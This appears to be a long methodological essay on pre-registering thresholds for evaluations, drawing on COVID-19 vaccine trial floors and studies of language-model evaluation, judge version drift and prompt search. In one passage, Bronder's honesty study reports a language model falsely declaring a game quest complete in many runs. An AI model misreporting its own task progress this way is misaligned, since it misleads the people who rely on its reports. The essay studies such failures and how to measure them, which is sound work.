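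Suppose the original program gets 80% of 400 questions right and a cheaper version gets 75% of another 400. The two-sided p-value is about 0.09, so the team can truthfully report "no significant difference" after a drop of five points. With only 40 questions each, it could report the same thing after a much larger drop. A smaller test therefore makes the claim easier to support, when it should make it harder.

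A non-inferiority test fixes this with a margin. If the margin is three points, the cheaper version passes only if the lower confidence bound on its score minus the original's is above −3. The test sets no upper limit on the difference. An equivalence test requires the difference to be small in both directions, so the team runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss of three points and one against a gain of three points, and both must succeed. In practice, the team checks that the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. With a small test, the interval is wide and the claim fails.

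For two versions tested on separate sets of questions, with no true difference between them, a non-inferiority test needs about

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / M²

questions for each version. M is the margin and σ² is the variance of a single answer, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at 80% accuracy. An equivalence test needs more, because either side can fail, so z_β rises from 0.84 to 1.28 for 80% power. These figures use one-sided tests at 2.5%:

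| Margin | Non-inferiority, questions per version | Equivalence, questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 34,000 |

If the cheaper version is truly one point worse, M in the formula shrinks from three points to two, and a non-inferiority test needs about 6,300 questions. Giving both versions the same questions greatly reduces the number needed, because only questions that exactly one version gets right then contribute to the uncertainty. If those make up 10% of the set, about 870 questions are enough when M is three points.

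Few teams can run a test large enough for a one-point margin, but they should still base the margin on what users would notice or care about rather than widen it to suit the test they have. Zhou (2026) justifies a margin in this way in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Zhou compared the toxicity of different language models' outputs, and treated two models as equivalent on average if the confidence interval for the difference lay within 0.10 on a logarithmic scale. A difference of 0.10 would change the average probability of toxicity from about 0.003 to 0.0033, which Zhou considers well below the usual gaps between models. Zhou set the margin before re-running the comparisons, which is weaker than setting it before the first run, but halving or doubling the margin does not change the conclusion.

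### Several gates or several chances

A registered plan often contains more than one threshold, and the effect on the false-positive rate depends on whether the team must clear all of them or at least one.

Suppose the customer-service program must reach 80% accuracy, give harmful answers less than 1% of the time, and respond within two seconds on average. The team tests each requirement at the 5% level and releases the program only if it passes all three. If the program falls short on one requirement, it can be released only if that test gives a false positive, so the overall false-positive rate is at most 5% and needs no correction. If the team instead tests the program in three languages and announces success when it clears the floor in any one, a program exactly at the floor in all three has about a 14% chance of being declared a success, assuming the tests are independent.

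Requiring a program to pass every gate reduces statistical power. If a good program has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent gates, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. For an 80% chance of passing all five, it needs a nearly 96% chance of passing each one.

Zhou's study has both structures. Its subject is the tail index, a number that describes how slowly outputs become rarer as they become more extreme. Zhou wanted to know whether two models could match on average toxicity, and on the average of their worst tenth of outputs, but still differ in tail index. A pair of models had to clear five gates:

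- equivalent average toxicity;
- an equivalent average for the worst tenth;
- at least 500 extreme outputs from each model;
- a good fit between the outputs and the assumed statistical distribution;
- an estimate that stayed stable when Zhou moved the cutoff for "extreme".

The pair then had to have non-overlapping confidence intervals and a difference of more than 0.10. Failing any requirement ended the claim for that pair. But Zhou's four models made six pairs, and any one pair would have been enough to support the hypothesis, so Zhou divided the 5% by six.

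No pair passed. The third gate had already rejected a misleading result in a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition. In that pilot, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to shift its tail index by 0.28, nearly three times the floor. The distribution fitted well, but the pilot had produced only 100 extreme outputs per condition, too few to pass the gate. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

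Zhou calculated the sample size with the same formula as above, using a two-sided 5% test. For the tail index, σ is close to 1, so detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 extreme outputs per model, and detecting 0.05 takes about 6,280. The formula assumes an ordinary test for a difference, but Zhou's passing rule was stricter. In simulations with 1,570 extreme outputs, a true difference of exactly 0.10 passed only about 46% of the time, and the pass rate didn't reach 80% until the true difference was about 0.15. As with the program at exactly 80%, when a floor applies to the observed value, a true effect equal to the floor will be observed below it about half the time.

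A team that wants several chances can divide the 5% equally among them, as Zhou did, or treat it as a budget, as Tacet does. With a budget, each claim uses part of the 5%, a supported claim adds some back, and the analyst doesn't need to know in advance how many claims there will be. The plan has to fix the order of the claims as well as their thresholds, because the order can change which claims succeed. In one of Abuah's examples, two claims with p-values of 0.002 and 0.014 both succeed if the stronger one goes first, because its success adds back enough of the budget for the weaker one to pass. In reverse order, only the stronger claim succeeds.

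### Large enough to detect, too small to matter

With enough data, even a trivial effect passes a significance test. A pre-registered minimum effect size prevents a team from presenting such an effect as a success. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how significance and effect-size thresholds can be used together.

Moon tested a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state the scoring rule in a language model's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and abstaining earns a threshold value t, so a model should answer only if its probability of being right is above t. Moon studied 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of small open models.

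In one experiment, Moon showed each checkpoint its own earlier answer to a question and a stated probability that the answer was correct, then had it choose between giving the answer and abstaining. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that applies the threshold correctly answers when the threshold is 50% and abstains when it is 90%. Moon's measure of responsiveness is 1 for a model that always applies the threshold correctly and 0 for one that ignores it.

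The average effect was 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.034 to 0.039. It was significantly above zero (one-sided p < 0.001), but Moon had also set cutoffs for practical size. An estimate of at least 0.30 would count as a clear yes, and an upper confidence bound below 0.10 as a clear no. The result was therefore a clear no, although the checkpoints did respond slightly to the threshold. The 0.30 cutoff is debatable, since Moon notes that a model that shifts gradually around the right thresholds could score only 0.22, but the observed effect is well below that too.

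Moon applied two versions of these bands. Under the point rule, an estimate in the top band was enough for a clear yes, while the interval rule also required the lower confidence bound to be in that band. The two rules disagreed on one result, which concerned how often the checkpoints declined questions they would have answered correctly. Moon estimated how much more often this happened than it would have if the checkpoints had relied on their own ratings of their answers. The estimate was 0.068, above the cut of 0.05, but the interval ran from 0.012 to 0.122, so the result was a clear yes under the point rule and "in between" under the interval rule. Moon faced the same choice as the team with 400 questions and reported both verdicts.

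A one-sided test can miss a change in the unexpected direction, as another of Moon's hypotheses shows. Moon predicted that checkpoints with an explicit option to abstain would use it more often when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. They used it 0.8 percentage points less often, and the whole confidence interval was below zero. Because the test counted only an increase, the p-value was 1.000, and Moon reported that the hypothesis was not supported. A two-sided test would have found a significant decrease.

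Moon's plan also used both structures described above. One hypothesis required all 12 checkpoints to score worse than a model that always abstained, and all 12 did. For the main set of six tests, Moon used Holm's procedure, in which the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/6, the next smallest below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. Moon computed a hash of the plan before the main run, but the record is Moon's own, and the only outside timestamp comes from just before grading. The outputs behind the 0.037 already existed by then, so readers have to take Moon's word that the bands were set first.

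### The COVID-19 vaccine floor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, set a well-known registered floor in June 2020, before any large trial of a COVID-19 vaccine had reported results. Its *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) recommended that a vaccine's estimated efficacy be at least 50%, with a lower confidence bound above 30%. An efficacy of 50% means that vaccinated people catch the disease at half the rate of people who received a placebo.

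The FDA thus combined the two rules, with a different number for each. The 50% threshold required the best estimate to be high enough for a useful vaccine, and the 30% threshold limited the chance of passing by luck. The guidance, which was not legally binding, applied the same criterion to any early analysis and told developers to control the false-positive rate across all their analyses and outcomes. If a developer compared a new vaccine with a proven one instead of a placebo, the guidance set a non-inferiority margin that required the lower bound on relative efficacy to be above −10%.

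Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) expressed the floor as a number of people who fell ill in the trial of the vaccine Pfizer developed with the German company BioNTech. Half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo. If the vaccine did nothing, about half of the people who fell ill would be in the vaccine group. At 30% efficacy, the vaccine group's share would be 0.7/1.7, or 41%, and at 50% it would be a third. The statisticians could therefore wait for a set number of cases and check how many came from the vaccine group.

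| Total cases | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Estimated efficacy at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% |
| 92 | 25 | 62.7% |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52.3% |

The statisticians set the limits using a Bayesian calculation. They started with a wide range of possible efficacies centred on a pessimistic 30%, updated it with the case counts, and calculated the probability that the true efficacy was above 30%. Success required a probability above 99.5% at an interim analysis or above 98.6% at the end. Analysing the data five times gives a useless vaccine more chances to pass, so Pfizer chose these figures to hold the overall false-positive rate to 2.5%. Pfizer calculated that a vaccine with a true efficacy of 30% would pass 2.1% of the time.

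At the final analysis, the lower bound was harder to meet than the FDA's 50% minimum for estimated efficacy. With 54 cases in the vaccine group and 110 in the placebo group, estimated efficacy would have been 50.9%, but Pfizer's rule allowed at most 53 vaccine cases. A vaccine with a true efficacy of 50% had only a 43.9% chance of success. The chance rose to 86.6% at a true efficacy of 60% and to more than 99.9% at 70%.

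Pfizer approved this version of the plan on 2 November 2020, and according to the FDA the first interim analysis used data up to 4 November. Those dates are uncomfortably close, but an earlier Pfizer protocol has the same limits for all five analyses. The only relevant change was that the company dropped the analysis at 32 cases, for what it called operational reasons. Removing a chance to pass while leaving the other limits unchanged can't raise the false-positive rate.

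The vaccine's efficacy was well above the limits. The first interim analysis, at 94 cases, showed an efficacy of 90%, as Castaneda reported for Clinical Trials Arena; the nearest limit was 62.7%. The final analysis included 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, and showed an efficacy of 95.0%, with an interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. The FDA's briefing document gives the final probability threshold as 99.5%, not the 98.6% in the plan, but the efficacy was high enough that the discrepancy made no difference.

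The trial also had a separate one-sided stopping rule for harm, because some earlier experimental vaccines against related viruses had made disease worse in animals. The trial would have stopped if the vaccine group had an excess of severe cases that would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time.

### A result just under the floor

The German company CureVac had a much closer result. In mid-June 2021, it reported that its COVID-19 vaccine had an interim efficacy of 47% and had not met the trial's statistical criteria for success. DW's news report *Coronavirus* (2021) put the number of cases at that point at 134. Two weeks later, on 30 June, CureVac (2021) announced an efficacy of 48% against COVID-19 of any severity, based on 228 cases, and said that the trial had met the criteria.

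The extra 94 cases turned failure into success, not the one-percentage-point difference in the estimate. A rough calculation that ignores differences in follow-up and the correction for repeated looks puts the lower bound at about 25% with 134 cases and 32% with 228. If CureVac was testing against 30%, as the FDA had recommended, the same vaccine with almost the same estimate would pass because the interval became narrower.

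The final estimate was still below 50%, so the vaccine missed the floor in the FDA's guidance, although CureVac could truthfully say that its trial had succeeded. The lower bound made Pfizer's limit at 164 cases strict. With CureVac's 228 cases, the lower bound was easier to clear, and the vaccine fell short on the estimate instead. If a plan registers a threshold for only the estimate or only the lower bound, people can still argue about the other.

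CureVac's trial result was open to dispute. The company counted 15 variants of the virus among its cases and found the original strain almost absent, so its vaccine faced a harder test than Pfizer's had. *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV* reports an efficacy of 70.7% against moderate to severe disease. According to *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases*, the trial showed complete protection against hospitalization and death, but CureVac did not apply for market authorization. The finding of complete protection probably rests on few cases.

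### Why 50%?

The FDA had no formula for its floor. A week after the guidance came out, Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, said, "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No" (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). He said the figure reflected what the agency could tolerate. If the floor were much below 50%, the lower bound would admit vaccines with very little efficacy. If it were 70% or 80%, there might be no vaccine until enough people had become immune by catching the disease.

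This is a justification, even without a calculation, because it weighs the harm of accepting a poor vaccine against the harm of rejecting a useful one. But it supports a range more than a single number, since it doesn't rule out 45% or 55%. Marks thought eradicating the virus would take a vaccine with about 70% efficacy. Inside Health Policy noted that Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had said days earlier that he would "settle" for 75%. Heidt, in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*, reported that vaccine experts disagreed about whether 50% was too low or too demanding.

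Critics of floors can fairly call such a number arbitrary, but how much this matters depends on the result. Pfizer's 95% would have passed at 50%, at 70% or at Fauci's 75%, so nobody needed to settle which was right. CureVac's 48% would have passed at 45% and missed at 50%, so the verdict depended on a choice that the FDA could not derive from anything. The floor was on record before either result, so nobody could have chosen it to favour either company. But registering a floor does not make it less arbitrary, and it does not help if the floor was too low from the start.

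A related objection is that floors reduce a continuum to pass or fail. In the earlier example with 400 questions and the stricter rule, the program fails with 333 correct answers and passes with 334, but the extra correct answer is hardly any evidence. It multiplies the odds that the true accuracy is 85% rather than 80% by (0.85/0.80)/(0.15/0.20), or about 1.4. A reader who learns only that one program passed and another failed may think they differ greatly even when their scores are almost the same.

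But the decision itself is often binary. A team either puts the program into service or doesn't, and a regulator either authorizes a vaccine or doesn't, so somebody has to draw a line eventually. If they don't draw it early, they will draw it when everyone can see which side the result will be on. The objection does show that the verdict shouldn't be treated as a summary of the evidence. Readers also need the estimate and its interval, and a middle band like Moon's lets a team report that a result near the line is undecided.

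The FDA eventually dropped its 50% minimum, according to a later report linked from the trade publication Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. The updated guidance required only that estimates and confidence intervals be "appropriately justified". That wording lets the agency take account of new variants and of milder or more severe disease, which a single figure could not do for CureVac. It also lets a developer argue for a particular level of efficacy after seeing its results, unless it has registered its own floor.

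## What has to be locked besides the threshold?

A team can get its program past a fixed threshold by dropping 15 awkward questions, as in the earlier example. It can do the same by changing the instructions or the marking after seeing the results.

Innocent changes can have the same effect. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a language model play a text adventure in which it searches for a hidden site and eventually gives a verdict on its quest. The game ends automatically if the model succeeds, so a model that declares its quest complete is always wrong. When the only possible verdicts were "complete" and "unreachable", the model wrongly chose "complete" in 22 of 40 games. After Bronder added a third verdict, "incomplete", the model made that error in 7 of 40 games on the same four maps. Under a pre-registered limit of 20% for such claims, the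 model would have failed the first run with 55% and passed the second with 17.5%. The runs took place at different times, so Bronder cautions that a change to the hosted model could account for some of the difference.

### What a clinical trial locks

Researchers running a clinical trial lock the protocol, the analysis plan and the data, usually in that order. The protocol specifies who can take part, what treatment they get and how the researchers will measure the outcome, and each version has its own number and date. The European Medicines Agency's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) says the protocol should include the main features of the analysis, and allows statisticians to complete a separate, more detailed analysis plan later. It also calls for formal records of when they finalised that plan and when anyone learned which patients received which treatment (unblinding).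 An outsider can then check that the plan came first. *Statistical Data Analysis*, a page of British guidance for trial teams, also recommends finalising the plan before unblinding.

The data need a separate lock because staff have to correct raw trial data before analysis. They remove duplicate entries, chase missing dates, and decide whether a doubtful illness counts as a case. Each correction involves some judgment, and someone who knew the treatment groups could settle the doubtful cases in the drug's favour. The team therefore finishes its corrections while still blind to the treatment groups and then locks the database. After that, any change to an entry requires a documented exception. Slides on trial data by Bregnhoj for the European Medicines Agency list finalising the data sets before analysis as a distinct stage.

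In an open-label trial, doctors and patients can see who is getting which treatment. According to the statistical services company Quanticate, researchers running such a trial can amend the analysis plan only until the first patient's first visit, while those running a blinded trial can amend it until database lock. Most AI evaluations resemble open-label trials because the team can read the program's answers as they arrive, often within minutes. The team therefore has to lock everything before the first run.

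### What an AI evaluation locks

An AI evaluation has more movable parts than the phrase "we tested the model" suggests.

| Part | How it can change the score | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates it or runs a compressed copy | Dated version name and provider, or a hash of the weights |
| Instructions and prompts | One added sentence can change the model's behaviour | Exact text, or its hash if the text is secret |
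| Sampling settings | More randomness or less reasoning time gives different answers | Every setting, including defaults |
| Tools and documents | The model gains web search or a newer set of documents | List of tools and version of the documents |
| Questions and reference answers | Someone drops questions or corrects the key | Hash of the data file |
| Answer extraction | The code picks out the wrong part of a long response | The code itself |
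| Scorer | A new judge marks more leniently | Judge version, instructions and settings |
| Runs | The team reports the best run instead of the average | Number of runs and the rule for combining them |

Adding one sentence to a prompt can greatly change the results. When Bronder added a sentence explaining that declaring the quest complete does not complete it, false verdicts on the same six maps fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58, partly because only 10 games reached a verdict, down from 43.

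Answer extraction can turn an answer into its opposite. In one game the player model wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the model that translated its messages into game moves recorded a halt with the verdict "complete". Such errors were rare. In Bronder's last series, the player had clearly given 245 of the 256 final verdicts. But 10 of the other 11 were "complete", and most of them came from two of the five experimental conditions. When the three narrative voices were ranked by how often the model made strong claims, excluding the 11 moved the game's "heroic" narrator from joint first to last.

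In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code, prompts, settings and scoring rules with every run. It also advises them to keep full logs as well as average scores. The network recommends numbering each version of an evaluation, so that a change from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 means a significant redesign and a change from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 means a bug fix. It insists that scoring stay the same across comparisons but is more flexible about prompts, because evaluators may underestimate one model if they use a prompt that suits another.

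### Hosted models that change under one name

The model is the hardest part to lock if it runs on someone else's computers. *Version Drift*, an essay on AI evaluation, describes how the large providers name their models. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names with each new release. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, and Anthropic has both fixed names and older convenience names that point to a dated release. An evaluator who registers a name that can later point to a different model has not locked the model. The same problem arises when a developer enters one version of a model on a leaderboard and releases another.

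*Version Drift* distinguishes changes to the model from changes to its configuration, the surrounding system and the evaluation. A provider might alter the model's weights, a team might rewrite the model's instructions or rebuild its document index, and an evaluator might patch the scoring code. Any of these changes can make the model seem to have got worse. The essay cites Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several kinds of task. They could measure the differences but not fully trace their causes, because only the provider could see what it had changed.

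Even a fixed version name leaves some uncertainty. The International Network warns that two providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, for example if one stores the weights at lower precision to save money. It suggests checking a few results against published scores before the main run. Answers also vary from run to run, even when the evaluator sets the randomness to zero. Bronder played each of four maps ten times with one fixed configuration, and on three of them no outcome occurred in more than seven games. Locking therefore lets someone rerun a test, but they should expect scores to vary around the old one.

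### Commit, hash, timestamp, run record

Once the team has decided what to lock, it has to leave evidence that a stranger can check. The usual procedure has four steps.

The team puts its plan, prompts, questions and code in a folder and saves a snapshot of the files, called a commit, usually with the program Git. Git calculates each commit's ID from the files, the date and the previous commit's ID, so altering an old commit changes its ID and the ID of every later one.

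Next, the team calculates a hash of the plan. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing "80%" to "75%" in the plan produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The team can publish the hash immediately and keep the file secret until later, which is useful when the file contains test questions.

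The team then gives the hash to a party it does not control, such as a public registry or a timestamping service, which records when the hash arrived. Finally, the team runs the evaluation with software that writes the commit's ID into the results file, and a flag showing whether the files had changed since the commit.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in a private repository | The order of versions, if the author is honest | The real date, since the author can set the clock or rebuild the history |
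| Hash | The file is the same one the author hashed | When the author wrote it, or what the author had already seen |
| Outside timestamp | The file existed by that date | That no results existed by that date |
| Run record with commit ID | Which version of the rules and code the run used | That there were no other runs |

A hash also doesn't show that there was only one plan. A team could hash five plans, with floors of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, and later reveal whichever one suits the result. A registry that lists all of a team's deposits makes this harder.

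The outside timestamp limits how late the team could have written the plan, but the reader also needs to know how early the team could have had results, which was the difficulty with Moon's timestamp. A team can establish this by testing a model that nobody outside its developer could use until after the timestamp, or by drawing the test questions with a random number that a public source publishes after the timestamp. The International Network's definition of pre-registration has a similar effect, because it requires evaluators to review and approve their experiments before they start setting up the model they will test.

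### The physics-literacy registration

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested whether three leading models could work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, such as one where a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration. For each world, Zhang locked a file containing the predictions, the criteria for passing, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging answers.

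Zhang wrote the file's SHA-256 hash into its header and attached a permanent label to the commit. (The calculation presumably leaves out the line with the hash, since adding that line changes the file.) Software in the repository recalculates the hash at every commit and compares it with the header. If even one character of the registered text has changed, the two don't match and the commit fails. Zhang also had the test software stop if the model name the provider returned differed from the registered name.

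The hash check prevents quiet changes to the criteria by accident, or by a colleague who improves the wording without thinking. Zhang's claim that it makes quiet changes "impossible rather than merely discouraged" doesn't hold for the repository's owner, who could change the file, recalculate the hash and update the header so that the check still passes. The change would appear in the repository's history unless the owner rewrote that too. Only a copy of the original hash held by someone else would rule out a quiet change by the owner.

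If Zhang found a flaw in a registered file, the rule was to leave the file unchanged and lock a new version. Two of the three worlds have two locked versions. Under the original prompt in the steady-push world, GPT-5.5 never met a criterion for how well it organised its rules. Zhang added a paragraph asking for the smallest possible set of rules with references between them, and the overall share of trials that met this criterion doubled. The paper's main results come from the later version. The lock rightly left Zhang free to improve the prompt after seeing results. Because both versions stayed on record, readers can see that the models passed more often with the later prompt.

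A locked instrument can still be inaccurate. Zhang used two AI judges and had a human settle their disagreements when they differed on more than 25% of cases. In one world, where models had to avoid a long list of physics terms, one judge flagged words that were not in the response or not on the list. The human audit found such errors in 16 of that judge's 18 disputed verdicts. Zhang calls pre-registration "a floor and not a ceiling" because hashing the judge's instructions does not prevent these errors.

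### Eighteen seconds

Bronder's registration depended more on the run record. Bronder committed the rules for the series with the third verdict at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026, 18 seconds before the main run began. The results file contains the ID of that commit and a flag showing that nobody had changed the files since.

The eighteen-second gap is enough to show that the rules came before any results from the run, because the games took hours. But it was too short for anyone else to read the rules and object. Bronder also already knew the game from the earlier series, which had used four of the same maps, and from a small trial run just before the launch.

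Bronder discloses that other parts of the record are weaker. The formal sign-off for this series came after launch, with a dated note, on the grounds that the decision to launch had been approval in substance. Bronder was also late in finalising the script for reading out the results. The games with the extra explanatory sentence ran from the same commit, but the flag showed uncommitted changes, which Bronder thinks were probably to a script still in development. Bronder drafted the rules for the first series while the games were running, though before reading any of them. Only the last series had full approval before launch.

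The arrangement was self-imposed, with no outside registry, and Bronder made the repository public only when submitting the paper. A dishonest author could forge the order of events by keeping the genuine games and changing only the commit ID at the top of the log file, so Bronder's argument that forgery would mean fabricating hours of game logs seems too strong. Readers can check the logs against their published hashes and recalculate every table from them, but logs altered before publication would also pass both checks. Nothing suggests that Bronder altered the logs, and a forged record would probably be tidier. Bronder plans to use cryptographic timestamps and a third-party registry for the next series.

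### When the judge changes

Many evaluators use a language model to mark answers and switch to newer versions as they come out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how this affects scores. They compared old and new versions from three families of models whose weights anyone can download and keep: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. All six judges used the same instructions to score a set of 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Of these, 48 were "anchors", a reference set that included 12 sound proposals and 12 with flaws that human reviewers had confirmed.

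Zhang and Yang made six locks, one for each stage of the work. For each lock, they recorded SHA-256 hashes of the settings, prompts and analysis code before any judge produced output for that stage. They also logged 17 amendments. One concerned an exploratory analysis, which had suggested that giving both judges a list of a proposal's defects brought their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang registered the direction, scale and one-sided test for this effect before trying it on the Mistral pair, and it did not appear (p = 0.66). The test was too small to rule the effect out, but they could no longer present it as a general finding.

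The table expresses shifts in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. "Separation" is the gap between the judge's scores for sound and flawed anchors.

| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation, old to new | Turnover in the top 30% | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% | 18% |
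| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% | 86% |

In two of the three pairs, the newer judge was not stricter than the older one, contrary to a common assumption. Zhang and Yang also tested whether the new judges knew more about the subject. Giving both versions the same background facts changed the gap between them by only 0.06 SD, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect.

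The loss of spread in the Mistral pair is a bigger problem than the average shift, because the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It wrote a different justification for each proposal and listed more defects for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones, but almost none of this affected the score. Changing the randomness setting didn't help. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread, and the same judge worked normally on a separate set of code reviews. An evaluator would therefore have to lock the judge and its instructions together, and check them on the kind of material the judge will score.

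The 59% turnover is much weaker evidence that the new judge had stopped working than the concentration of its scores on a single value. If the new judge had picked its top 30% at random, about 70% of the old selection would have dropped out, so 59% is close to chance. But the old Mistral judge was also erratic, and 38% of its own selection changed when it scored everything a second time. In that follow-up, changing versions added about 14 percentage points to the two judges' average turnover on a rerun, which implies a total of roughly 34%. With so many tied scores, the turnover also depends heavily on the tie-breaking method.

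### Three kinds of failure

Zhang and Yang explain these results with a simple model of a judge. The score for a proposal x is

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a score without changing the order. A new version can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different remedy.

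If only b changes, the judge becomes more lenient or stricter but ranks the proposals as before. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin. An evaluator can calibrate by scoring the anchors with both versions and working out how to convert old scores to new ones.

If the criterion weights w change, the order of the proposals can change, and the old overall scores can't be converted into new ones. Suppose one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 4 and 8. A judge that weights the criteria equally gives both a 6. If its successor gives soundness three quarters of the weight, the scores become 7 and 5, and no formula can turn a 6 into both. The evaluator has to rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.

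If g becomes nearly flat, different proposals get the same score. The remedy for this loss of resolution is to avoid using the new judge in that setting.

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen pair mainly as a change of origin, Gemma as a change of order and Mistral as a loss of resolution. The two Gemma versions agreed on rankings much less than either agreed with itself on a second pass, which is better evidence of a change of order than the more striking difference in their scores. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. Correcting every score by the same amount would not remove that difference, but a judge that merely spread its scores more widely would produce the same pattern without changing the order.

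They propose a test of about 200 calls on the anchors before anyone adopts a new judge:

- If more than half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30, don't use it.
- If the two versions agree on rankings less than each agrees with itself, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
- If the ranking holds but the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions, calibrate.

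The cutoffs were chosen after much of the data had been seen, so the test's success on the original pairs proves little. The cutoffs for separation and disagreement were then frozen and applied to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 SD on the anchors, and the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions about whether a proposal scored at least 6. Under the rule, these results required calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD, and calibration reduced the disagreement from 33% to 19%.

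That is the study's most worrying result for anyone with a registered floor. A third of the verdicts changed even though neither judge had collapsed and the floor stayed at 6, and nearly a fifth still differed after the recommended repair. The ranking question, which was not among the frozen cutoffs, would have been a better guide. The two GPT versions agreed with each other less than each agreed with itself, and the same was true of the old and new versions in all three original pairs. By the study's own test, an evaluator should have rescored or kept the old judge every time.

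### When to replace a locked version

Evaluators cannot always keep the old judge. If a provider retires a hosted model, nobody can repeat the evaluation. Evaluators can avoid this by using judges whose weights they can store, though these may be less capable than the best hosted ones. The system under test is a harder case, because users will move to the new version whether or not anyone has evaluated it. Evaluators may then learn little about the version in use from a careful test of last year's.

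*Version Drift* recommends retesting not only at fixed intervals but also after a new model version, revised instructions, a rebuilt document index, a new tool, a different provider, or an unexplained shift in behaviour. The size of the retest should depend on what changed and how much harm an error could do. Fixing a scoring bug may require only recalculating scores from stored answers, while a new model may require rerunning the whole evaluation. The essay suggests labelling the old result as provisional for the new version until the retest is done, and as expired once the provider has withdrawn the version that was tested.

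The essay recommends keeping a frozen set of anchor questions to compare old and new results, and updating a second set as new problems appear so the evaluation stays relevant. But the anchors have to resemble the rest of the material. The 48 anchors in the judge study understated the GPT shift and overstated the Gemma shift, so a team whose score is near its floor should rescore everything.

It also helps to change one part at a time. Suppose a team's old program scored 82% with the old judge, and its new program scores 80% with a new judge. The two-point drop could come from the program or the judge, since both changed. The team kept the old program's answers, so it has the new judge mark them. They score 78%, which means the new program is two points better when the same judge marks both.

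The registered floor of 80% applies only to scores from the old judge. If that judge is still available, the team should use it for the official verdict on the new program. If it is not, the team can set a new floor in a dated amendment, based on how the new judge marks the old answers, but must do so before the new judge marks the new program. If the old judge is gone and the team kept only the percentages, nobody can tell how much of the two-point drop came from the program.

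## What if the test can be rerun at will?

An outside timestamp proves little if the team could have seen results before it registered its plan, and a team that tests an AI program usually could have. Suppose our team can run its 500 questions in a few minutes for a few dollars. It tries 20 sets of instructions on Monday, registers the best one on Tuesday with a floor of 80%, and runs the official test on Wednesday. The registration is genuine and comes before the official results, but the team already knew roughly what those results would be.

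If the program's true accuracy is 78% with every set of instructions, the luckiest set will score about 81.5% on the 500 test questions, or somewhat less because the program tends to miss the same questions each time. Rerunning that set on the same questions will give much the same score. On 500 new questions, it would reach 80% only about 15% of the time.

People who study an existing survey or medical database can also look at the data first and register afterwards. Psychologists who recruit volunteers have some protection, because a second attempt takes weeks and costs money. John Horton and colleagues concluded that registration is pointless for experiments on language models. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) quotes them but argues that registration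 is needed because time and money no longer limit how much researchers can search.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro shows how far a search can go with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. She tested whether language models do the same, and varied six things that a researcher would have to decide:

- nine models from three families;
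- three system prompts;
- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer;
- three ways of presenting the anchor;
- five estimation questions;
- whether to drop outliers.

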